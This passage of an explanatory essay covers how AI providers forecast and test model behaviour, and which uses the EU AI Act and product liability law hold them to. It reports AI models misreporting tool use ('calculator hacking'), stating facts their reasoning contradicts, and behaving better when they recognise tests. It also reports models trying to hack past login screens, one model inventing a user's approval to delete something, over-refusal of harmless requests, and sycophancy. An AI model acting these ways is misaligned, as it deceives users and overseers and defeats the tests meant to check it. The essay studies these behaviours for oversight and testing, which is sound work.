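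Extremist content accounts for three of the six cases that the Challenging Prompts got wrong. All four models scored zero on those prompts, which implied no change between models, but the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6. In other cases, the prompts predicted a change in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the Challenging Prompts about violent wrongdoing, but the real rate of such replies fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

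Failure rates on hard prompts are also much higher than those in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the hard prompts about hate but produced hateful content in 0.039% of its replies to the public, a rate nearly 150 times lower.

Exact rates were harder to forecast than directions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

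| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation predicted rates no better than assuming that they would not change. It came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 whose rates were more stable. This is useful because a company that assumes no change can never foresee that something is about to get worse. But before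 release, the company does not know which categories will change, so it cannot tell which forecasts to trust.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as predicted. To find the cause of these errors, the researchers re-ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live product, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers expect to fix much of this with better engineering, although products that use tools are harder to simulate.

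The simulation also has some success at finding new problems. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release. But it was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases, and it was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find a rarer kind.

Nine of the 13 large changes come from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in advance, then improved the method after the model's release but before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made their own method look worse.

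### What outsiders can test

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could take their place. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat with five newer OpenAI models. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published.

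The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is better than one might expect from such old and simple material. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote at most two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the older models in the original conversations did not have this fault.

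Private data still worked better in the comparison by Williams and colleagues, where predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but should be cautious about declaring one model safer than another based on a small difference.

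WildChat was much less useful for behaviour that depends on tools or longer tasks. In six such categories, which included lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few enormous misses probably explain this figure, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 times across eight categories of misleading behaviour that include all six. Either way, short chats from 2023 contain few of the situations in which an AI agent can go wrong.

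Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's reasoning, which may contradict the false answer it gives. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misleading behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, the error roughly tripled.

Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies, which no company can do with its own data. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. Both methods rated the same model better in 53 of 55 pairs.

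Sheahan and Carroll do not know what explains this agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal something about a model's tendency to do serious harm, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as agreeing to things too readily. In the second case, the score measures rare and serious harm less well than one would expect from its design. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI model, used as the judge, might favour other OpenAI models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge also came from OpenAI.

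An outside tester can therefore roughly estimate how often common failures occur in chat, and can compare different companies' products on the same prompts. The tester cannot check the estimates without the company's help, because only the company knows the real rates. Newer conversations, such as those Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected from volunteers, would probably improve these estimates, but someone would first have to check forecasts from them against real use.

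### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It undermines a test if the model then behaves differently. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. The paper points out that the software needed no desires or understanding to do this, and neither would an AI model.

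Test results are weaker evidence of safety if an AI can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is malicious, and that a malicious assistant would insert a security flaw in 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is malicious falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant would recognise every test and avoid inserting flaws, it would also pass all 1,000, so the chance would still be 50%.

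Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's other models.

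AI models can often recognise conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests as tests. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The real conversations it mislabelled were often ones where users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The simulated conversations look real because they replay real ones up to the last reply, including the user's spelling mistakes and missing context.

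The researchers also found reasoning about graders or oversight in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating, but in only about 0.1% of real conversations and a slightly smaller share of simulated ones.

Replaying a conversation does not remove every clue that it is a test. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by other companies' models, even after the last nine messages were regenerated. They advise testers to use conversations from the same model family as the model being tested. OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT, but an outsider who uses WildChat to test Claude cannot, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

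A test can be useful even if the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares test scenarios with the institute's use of the coding tool Claude Code. It argues that if a task would make a model equally suspicious in real use, the test still represents real use fairly well.

Evidence on how far models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour is limited, but recent results are less reassuring than older ones. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse but changed little on other tests.

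peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a larger effect in a newer model. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark, it cheated 7% of the time. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, since it came from one artificial task and a few days' work. It also measures what happens when a model is told about a test, which may differ from what happens when it works this out for itself.

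Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2, a sister release, during its safety audit. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to influence something the model chose to do in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe. Readers therefore do not know how far to discount the audit's results.

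*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Counting such remarks may understate how often models recognize tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company found evaluation awareness inside the model that the model never put into words.

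### Common failures and rare disasters

How often a product does harm in a situation depends on how often the situation arises and how likely the product is to go wrong in it. Ordinary use is the best source for how often the situation arises. A stress test can measure how likely the product is to go wrong, because testers can create the situation as many times as they like.

In a test described in its system card, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began with a login screen, but did not give them a password. Every model tried to guess or otherwise obtain one every time, and in about 20% of attempts Mythos 5.1 also tried to hack past the screen. If such a screen appeared in one real task in 10,000, Mythos 5.1 would try to hack past it in one task in 50,000. A random sample of 10,000 real tasks would then have about an 82% chance of containing no such attempt, while 100 purpose-built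 tasks would produce about 20. But Anthropic could not learn from the purpose-built tasks alone whether its customers would meet the problem daily or almost never.

OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. A company might accept that many clumsy answers, but not that many usable instructions for making a weapon. It has to look for such severe failures deliberately, however rare they are in ordinary use.

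Past frequency is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers choose what to send. If someone discovers a phrase that gets past a product's filters, others can copy it the same day, even if it never appeared in the previous month's conversations. For this kind of harm, a skilled tester who looks for such phrases before attackers find them is more useful than a larger random sample.

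Stress tests also miss some failures, because a product can pass many of them by refusing too much. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. A tester who sent only harmful requests would not find out that the model failed to comply with nearly one harmless request in five. Refusing a harmless request could itself do harm, for example if someone asked which medicines are dangerous to combine.

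Ordinary use can also reveal failures that no tester would think to write a case for. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model, which needed a user's approval before deleting something, had made up a quotation in which the user gave it. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the replies it checked. The company accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to describe well, and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

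OpenAI notes that deployment simulation requires an initial investment in infrastructure, but that a company can then cover more conversations by spending more on computing. For stress tests, by contrast, people have to invent each new set of cases. It therefore makes sense for a large provider to use replayed conversations to measure common failures across all uses of its products, and save its experts' time for the failures that would do the most damage. A start-up launching its first product has no conversations to replay, so it has to begin with public data, a small trial or an informed guess about its customers.

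Neither past conversations nor existing attack prompts work well as test cases when a new model attracts new uses. If a provider lets its chatbot make payments, no earlier conversation will contain a request to pay a bill. Testers can write such requests before launch, but they have to guess what customers will ask for and how often. Attack prompts also go out of date, since a new feature gives attackers a new target.

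In the GPT-5 releases, changes in what people asked caused fairly small forecasting errors. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a large change in what a model can do. Use also changes while the model stays the same. For the typical category in their study, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the product's instructions, but the researchers suggest that replaying only the most recent conversations would give better forecasts. Uses that the new model itself attracts will still first show up in the check after release, when customers have already started relying on the answers.

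## Which uses a provider must answer for

A provider may find from its logs that customers use its product in ways it never planned. Whether the provider should have tested for those uses before selling the product is partly a legal question. The European Union's AI Act addresses it in the most detail. The Act sorts AI products by intended use and applies its main testing rules only to those it classes as *high-risk*. Product liability law, which determines who pays when a product injures someone, takes more uses into account.

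### Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and actual use

Article 3(12) of the Act defines the *intended purpose* of an AI system as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents establish what that purpose is. If a brochure shows a nurse using the product, hospital use counts as intended, even if the provider privately planned to keep the product out of hospitals.

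Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable behaviour by people or other systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't require bad intent, so it includes a student telling a homework app about a family quarrel.

*Actual use* is what people do with the product, whether or not the provider intended it or could have foreseen it. Suppose a firm sells a tool that ranks applications for warehouse jobs, and instructs recruiters to read every application. The tool's intended purpose is to rank those applications. A busy recruiter who rejects everyone below tenth place unread is misusing the tool in a foreseeable way, and so is a manager who uses it to choose which employees to dismiss. The logs would show how often either happens.

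The Act classifies a product by its intended purpose, not its actual use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the provider must assess the intended use before it puts the product on the market. A hiring tool is therefore high-risk even if nobody has bought it yet. But a product that recruiters use every day can fall outside the category if it is intended for something else.

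### What the Act requires of high-risk products

Under the EU AI Act, a product can be high-risk in two ways. It may already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or be a safety component of a product that does. Or its intended purpose may include a use listed in Annex III, which has 25 entries in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

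The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. A provider can claim an exemption if its product performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has finished, or checks past decisions for inconsistencies. The exemption doesn't cover products that profile people by using personal data to evaluate traits such as their performance or reliability. Requiring a person to approve each result doesn't alone take a product out of the high-risk category.

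The European Commission gives examples of how it would classify particular products. The table shows some from hiring and education.

| What the product is meant to do | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Rank applicants for a shortlist | High-risk |
| Choose which social media users see a job advertisement, based on their characteristics | High-risk |
| Schedule interviews | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
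| Help an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Not high-risk |
| Grade exams that count towards a final mark | High-risk |
| Correct the exercises of someone who has chosen to practise a language | Not high-risk |

Article 9 sets out the testing rules for high-risk products. Testing must help the provider find the right measures for reducing risk, and must ensure that the product performs consistently for its intended purpose. The provider may test at any point in development but must do so before the product goes on the market. It must also choose, in advance, metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. For example, if the provider of the warehouse tool finds that the tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants, it may not then decide that anything below 5% is acceptable. But Article 9 sets no figure, so the provider could have chosen 5% before testing.

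Under the same Article's rules on risk, the provider must evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from the intended purpose, and consider whether the product is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. The requirement of consistent performance mentions only the intended purpose. Still, a provider could hardly decide how to guard against the recruiter who rejects applications unread if it hadn't tested how often the tool ranks a good applicant eleventh.

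These duties apply only to high-risk products. If a product's intended purpose keeps it out of that category, Article 9 does not require its provider to test for misuse, however foreseeable.

The rules are also not yet in force. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed this to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

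Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that products already on sale when the rules start to apply are covered only if they later change significantly. A private employer's hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 9 as long as its design stayed much the same. Products intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

### A product sold for everything

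The definition of intended purpose works well for a tool with one use. A general assistant is harder to classify, because its provider may advertise it for almost anything and never mention hiring or exams.

Under paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a product's intended purpose if the provider presents the product as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. The product is then high-risk. This applies especially where the product is capable of those uses and people can be expected to try them.

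To exclude a use, a provider must rule it out clearly and consistently in all its materials, so a disclaimer alone is not enough. Suppose a provider's website offers "an assistant for every task at work" and shows a manager comparing job applicants, while its terms of service prohibit employment decisions. The European Commission would still treat hiring as an intended use, because the provider's examples promote it.

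The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as effectively creating a presumption that broadly marketed products are high-risk, and warns that this may set a demanding standard. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly market their products for areas such as recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

Read literally, the paragraph could require a great deal of testing. If a provider excluded no uses and its assistant could plausibly be used for all 25 entries in Annex III, ruling out a 1% harm rate in each would take nearly 7,500 tests in total, all without harm. The provider would also need a separate scoring rule for each use, since wrongly grading an exam and wrongly refusing a loan are different failures. Some entries, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces, would not apply to a text assistant.

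Most providers would probably rather exclude high-risk uses than test for them. That would cost them some sales, but the draft requires only consistent descriptions and does not require the product to refuse excluded requests. A provider could therefore leave the high-risk category by rewriting its website, even if its product still ranked applicants on request.

The opposing reading is that the user sets the purpose. On this view, a company that sells a general tool has no particular use in mind, and an employer who uses it to rank applicants should answer for that decision. This is close to the British government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use.

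The Act's wording gives this reading some support. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a product so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The Article expressly includes general-purpose products not previously classed as high-risk, a provision that would apply less often if most general assistants were high-risk from the start. Under the Omnibus, an original provider that has "clearly specified" that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk one also does not have to help the new provider. Lawmakers therefore expected such statements to have some effect.

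The draft also blurs the Commission's own distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 12 treats the fact that a use is foreseeable as a reason to include it in the intended purpose, though two paragraphs earlier the Commission explains that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose.

The Commission's reading is convincing when a provider advertises a high-risk use, since advertising is part of the legal definition of intended purpose. It is weaker when the provider has said nothing about hiring. Even then, there is a practical argument for it, because the provider chose to sell the product for general use and knows the model far better than a small employer does.

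The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so yet. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) did not include a final version in its list of the latest steps in carrying out the Act.

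The Commission will have a strong influence on how the rule works for the best-known assistants. With some exceptions, the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of products whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### Duties that do not depend on the intended purpose

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it regulates according to their capabilities. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document how they trained and tested them, and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, including by red teaming, and assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety or society. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

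These duties apply whatever purpose a provider states for its product. But they concern the model and large-scale harm, so meeting them does not show whether a particular assistant ranks warehouse applicants fairly.

The Omnibus also amended the Act to ban AI products that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers products made for this purpose. It also covers products without adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using them.

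Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. An image generator's provider therefore cannot rely on terms that forbid such pictures. It needs to know whether its filters work, which in practice means testing them, and to act on what its logs show. For this kind of harm, the European Union has made providers answer for foreseeable misuse even if their product is not high-risk.

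### When a foreseeable use causes injury

Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation. It doesn't specify which tests a company must run, but a company that wants to avoid paying has to consider which uses a court would hold it responsible for.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. To decide this, courts must consider how the company presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for. According to the directive's introductory text, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. The text also states that warnings cannot make an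 otherwise defective product safe. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

The directive therefore holds the maker responsible for foreseeable use, whether or not the product is high-risk. But it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover discrimination on its own or purely financial loss, so someone who loses a job offer because of a biased ranking cannot claim under it.

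American law varies by state, but makers commonly have to guard against foreseeable misuse too. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against Ford over a crash at more than 100 miles an hour, even though the driver had been drinking. Ford had sold a high-performance car with tyres unsafe at such speeds, without adequately warning buyers. The court considered it foreseeable that someone would drive such a car that fast.

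Courts have only begun to apply these rules to chatbots, and one early dispute was whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The New Jersey bill on chatbot liability would make chatbots consumer products under that state's law.

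British law on product safety is narrower. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make rules about the risks products pose, including under reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. But it defines a product as a tangible item that results from a method of production. That definition includes a talking doll with a chatbot inside but not the same chatbot on a website, so ministers could not use this Act to require testing of an online chatbot before sale. Britain's main liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers goods and electricity, but it is uncertain whether it extends to software supplied online.

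### A general assistant that sorts job applications

Suppose a company with 30 employees uploads 200 job applications to a general assistant. If the office manager asks the assistant to sort them into folders by vacancy, it does the kind of clerical task that the Commission would exempt. If the manager then asks for the ten best, the assistant evaluates people, which is a listed use, and no exemption applies because this is profiling. An applicant might use the same assistant to improve a CV for one of those vacancies, which is not a high-risk use.

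The Act classifies products by their intended purpose rather than by individual requests, so who must test the assistant for use in hiring depends on what its provider has told customers.

If the provider advertises the assistant for recruitment, the provider must test it. If the provider promises help with any office task and excludes nothing, the Commission's draft still requires the provider to test it. Under the opposing reading, the employer has given the assistant a new purpose and must test it instead. If the provider has clearly ruled out hiring in all its materials, the employer must test it under both readings, and under the Omnibus the provider need not hand over its documentation.

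That last result is hard to defend as a way to get tests done. The employer knows what the vacancy requires and could submit the same CV under different names to see whether the ranking changes. But it cannot examine the model, and a company of 30 people is unlikely to know that it has become a provider, let alone set probabilistic thresholds.

A provider that excludes hiring could at least test whether the exclusion limits what customers can do. It could send the assistant 299 varied requests to rank applicants. If the assistant refused them all, the provider could be 95% confident that the assistant complies with at most 1% of such requests. This would be much easier than testing the rankings for fairness, since the grader would only have to check for a refusal.

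### A study helper that becomes a confidant

A teenager starts using a chatbot for homework and, after some months, mostly talks to it about feeling hopeless. Most people would consider this more dangerous than using AI to rank CVs, but the AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover it. The European Commission does not regard study aids that students choose for themselves as high-risk, unless they lead to a recognised qualification. Annex III does not list companionship, so a provider would not have to meet the high-risk testing rules just because it sold a chatbot as a friend. If the provider said that the chatbot treats depression, the chatbot might be a medical device, and the rules for regulated products could then apply.

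Liability law is more likely to reach this case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that its design encouraged his dependence. OpenAI responded in November 2025 that misuse and unforeseeable use had contributed to any harm. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

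Under California's standard jury instructions, a misuse defence can succeed only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. That is hard to argue about emotional conversations in general, since OpenAI's own figures imply tens of millions of messages a day about relationships and personal reflection. OpenAI has also tracked how often its models encourage emotional reliance, so it plainly expects such conversations with its newer models.

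A company is not liable just because it foresaw that teenagers would confide in its chatbot. The family must still show that the product was defective, or that the company failed to warn or take reasonable care, and that the defect or failure caused Adam's death. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The standard is what a reasonable company would have foreseen, so a company would not protect itself by avoiding research into how people use its products, even though its own figures can become evidence against it. A company that avoided this research would also lose the chance to find and fix a problem before anyone was hurt.

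### A use that the terms forbid and the logs record

Suppose the provider of a writing assistant does not intend it for exam grading and excludes that use in all its materials. Six months after launch, its logs show that teachers are pasting in thousands of exam answers a week and asking the assistant to mark them.

Grading exams is a listed use, but it is still not part of the assistant's intended purpose, which depends on what the provider says the assistant is for. Grading is now clearly a foreseeable misuse, but under Article 9 that matters only for products that are already high-risk. The provider can therefore know about the grading, leave it untested and still comply with the high-risk rules, as long as its materials continue to exclude it. If the provider added a "mark this essay" button or ran an advertisement showing a teacher grading with the assistant, grading would become an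 intended use.

A school that adopted the assistant for grading might take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Teachers who used it for grading on their own initiative would probably not realise that these duties might apply. An unfair mark is not an injury, so the pupils would have no claim under the Product Liability Directive.

The result would differ if a chatbot's logs showed parents asking for children's medicine doses, in breach of its terms of use. Annex III does not list this use either, but a wrong dose can injure a child. Under the directive, a court would ask whether parents could be expected to seek such advice, and the provider's logs would show that they could. The ban on sexual images goes further by requiring the provider to correct misuse it has observed, before anyone sues.

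A provider that finds a forbidden use in its logs can block the use and test the block, or accept the use and test how well the product performs it. The AI Act's classification rules also allow the provider to do neither. That is reasonable when the use is harmless, such as writing limericks with a tool sold for contracts. It is much less reasonable for exam grading, which the Act treats as high-risk when a provider openly offers it, and which affects pupils just as much when the provider forbids it.

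## The case for testing only high-risk uses, and the case against

Few providers could test every use of a general product in depth, so most have to choose which uses to test most thoroughly. One way is to sort uses into *risk tiers* by how much harm they could cause, and test all the uses in a tier to the same depth. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses works like a top tier.

Advocates of selective testing would test only the highest-risk uses before release. Those who favor comprehensive testing think this leaves out too much, especially for a chatbot that customers use for almost anything.

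### Why test only some uses

People who favor testing only high-risk uses argue that testing capacity is limited, that a few uses account for most serious harm, that providers can identify those uses before release, and that any problems they miss in other uses will be minor or can wait to be fixed.

Testing capacity is limited partly because expert judgment is scarcer than computing time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a mental health project involving more than 170 clinicians, in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses. Ruling out a 1% harm rate in each of ChatGPT's 24 topics would take 7,176 tests, so having experts check them all would mean about four times as much reviewing for just one version of the model. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable,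 so a careful provider would want more than one opinion on each.

A company with a billion users can afford to test every use, and if it runs too few tests, that may only reflect its spending choices. Small firms can more credibly say they lack the capacity. If a set of tests costs $200,000, a firm with a million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while a firm with 2,000 customers pays $100. A rule that every firm must test every use would therefore favour the largest companies.

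Small firms could save money by selling single-purpose products, which have fewer uses to test, or by sharing the cost of testing the underlying model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, raised a form of cost-sharing in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a developer could file confidential information about its model, including known failures, for device makers to refer to in their own applications. Each maker would still have to show that its device is safe. Neither option helps much with a small firm's general assistant, which may have as many uses as a large company's.

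Testing also delays products, which does harm if they would have helped people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. If a hospital tool would save ten lives a month and cause one death through its errors, delaying it three months for more testing would mean a net 27 additional deaths. If the testing halved the deaths from errors, the tool would need 54 months of use to make up for the delay.

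But nobody knows those numbers before testing. If the tool's errors killed 12 people a month, the same delay would save six lives. The argument from delay is also weaker when customers already have a good alternative, such as the previous version of the same chatbot.

Whether a few uses account for most serious harm depends on how one counts. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which would be 1.25 million of its reported 2.5 billion messages a day. Suppose ChatGPT responds harmfully to 1% of these messages and to one in 100,000 of the rest. It would then give about 12,500 harmful replies a day to messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 25,000 to other messages.

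A supporter of selective testing can answer that these replies are not equally bad, since one might contribute to a death while another wastes someone's afternoon. If a harmful reply to a suicidal person is on average ten times as bad as the others, then 0.05% of messages account for five-sixths of the harm. That is a strong reason to test those conversations most. But the calculation requires measuring the harm rate for both those conversations and ordinary messages, which selective testing would skip.

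To name the serious uses before release, a provider has to predict what customers will do. It can correct its predictions by watching its logs and adding a use to the top tier when it becomes common. This works fairly well when a use grows slowly, although the first people to adopt it do so before it has been tested. A provider can foresee some harms without studying its customers. For example, anyone who launches an image generator can expect requests for sexual images of real people.

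Problems are easier to fix after release in software than in most products. A chatbot's provider can replace the model for every user within a day or so, but no manufacturer could replace every implanted pacemaker that quickly. The FDA has asked whether closer monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

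A later fix also requires someone to notice the problem. Customers will probably complain about a wrong train time, but they may give a thumbs-up to a conversation in which a chatbot encourages their delusions.

### Why test everything people do

The argument for comprehensive testing starts from the fact that a general assistant has no fixed use, so a list of high-risk uses has to classify parts of the same conversation separately. A man might ask for help with a household budget, mention his debts, and twenty messages later ask whether his life insurance would pay off the mortgage, without ever saying that the conversation is no longer about budgeting. Hall Render reports that the FDA has asked how to assess medical tools whose conversations shift similarly, from giving information towards giving instructions.

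Software could detect when a conversation becomes sensitive and send it to a safer model, as OpenAI has started doing with some conversations. If this always worked, a provider could test the safer models thoroughly and the others lightly.

OpenAI compares the detection problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector caught 90% of the messages that contain signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 1.1 million messages correctly and 25 million by mistake each day, and it would miss 125,000. The missed messages could come from conversations about anything, so the provider would have to test the detector across every use.

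Scale is another reason to test widely. A failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 replies would happen 25,000 times a day on ChatGPT. Supporters of selective testing can reply that 10,000 tests would probably miss such a failure, so spreading tests over every use achieves little.

That reply is right about failures spread evenly across all conversations, but many failures are concentrated in certain kinds. An overall failure rate of one in 100,000 could come from a kind of conversation that makes up one in 10,000 and fails 10% of the time. Thirty tests of that kind of conversation would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. For finding such failures, varying the tests is more useful than running more of them.

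Supporters of comprehensive testing also argue that the maker is best placed to look for problems. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare groups are using this argument to persuade the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for these devices. A hospital knows its own patients better than the maker does, which favours some testing where the device is used. But no hospital oversees a chatbot that a teenager uses alone at home, and if the maker does not test it for that setting, probably nobody with access to the private conversations will.

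The company best placed to find a problem may not act on it. Three well-known failures show how differently finding a problem and acting on it can go wrong.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

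OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

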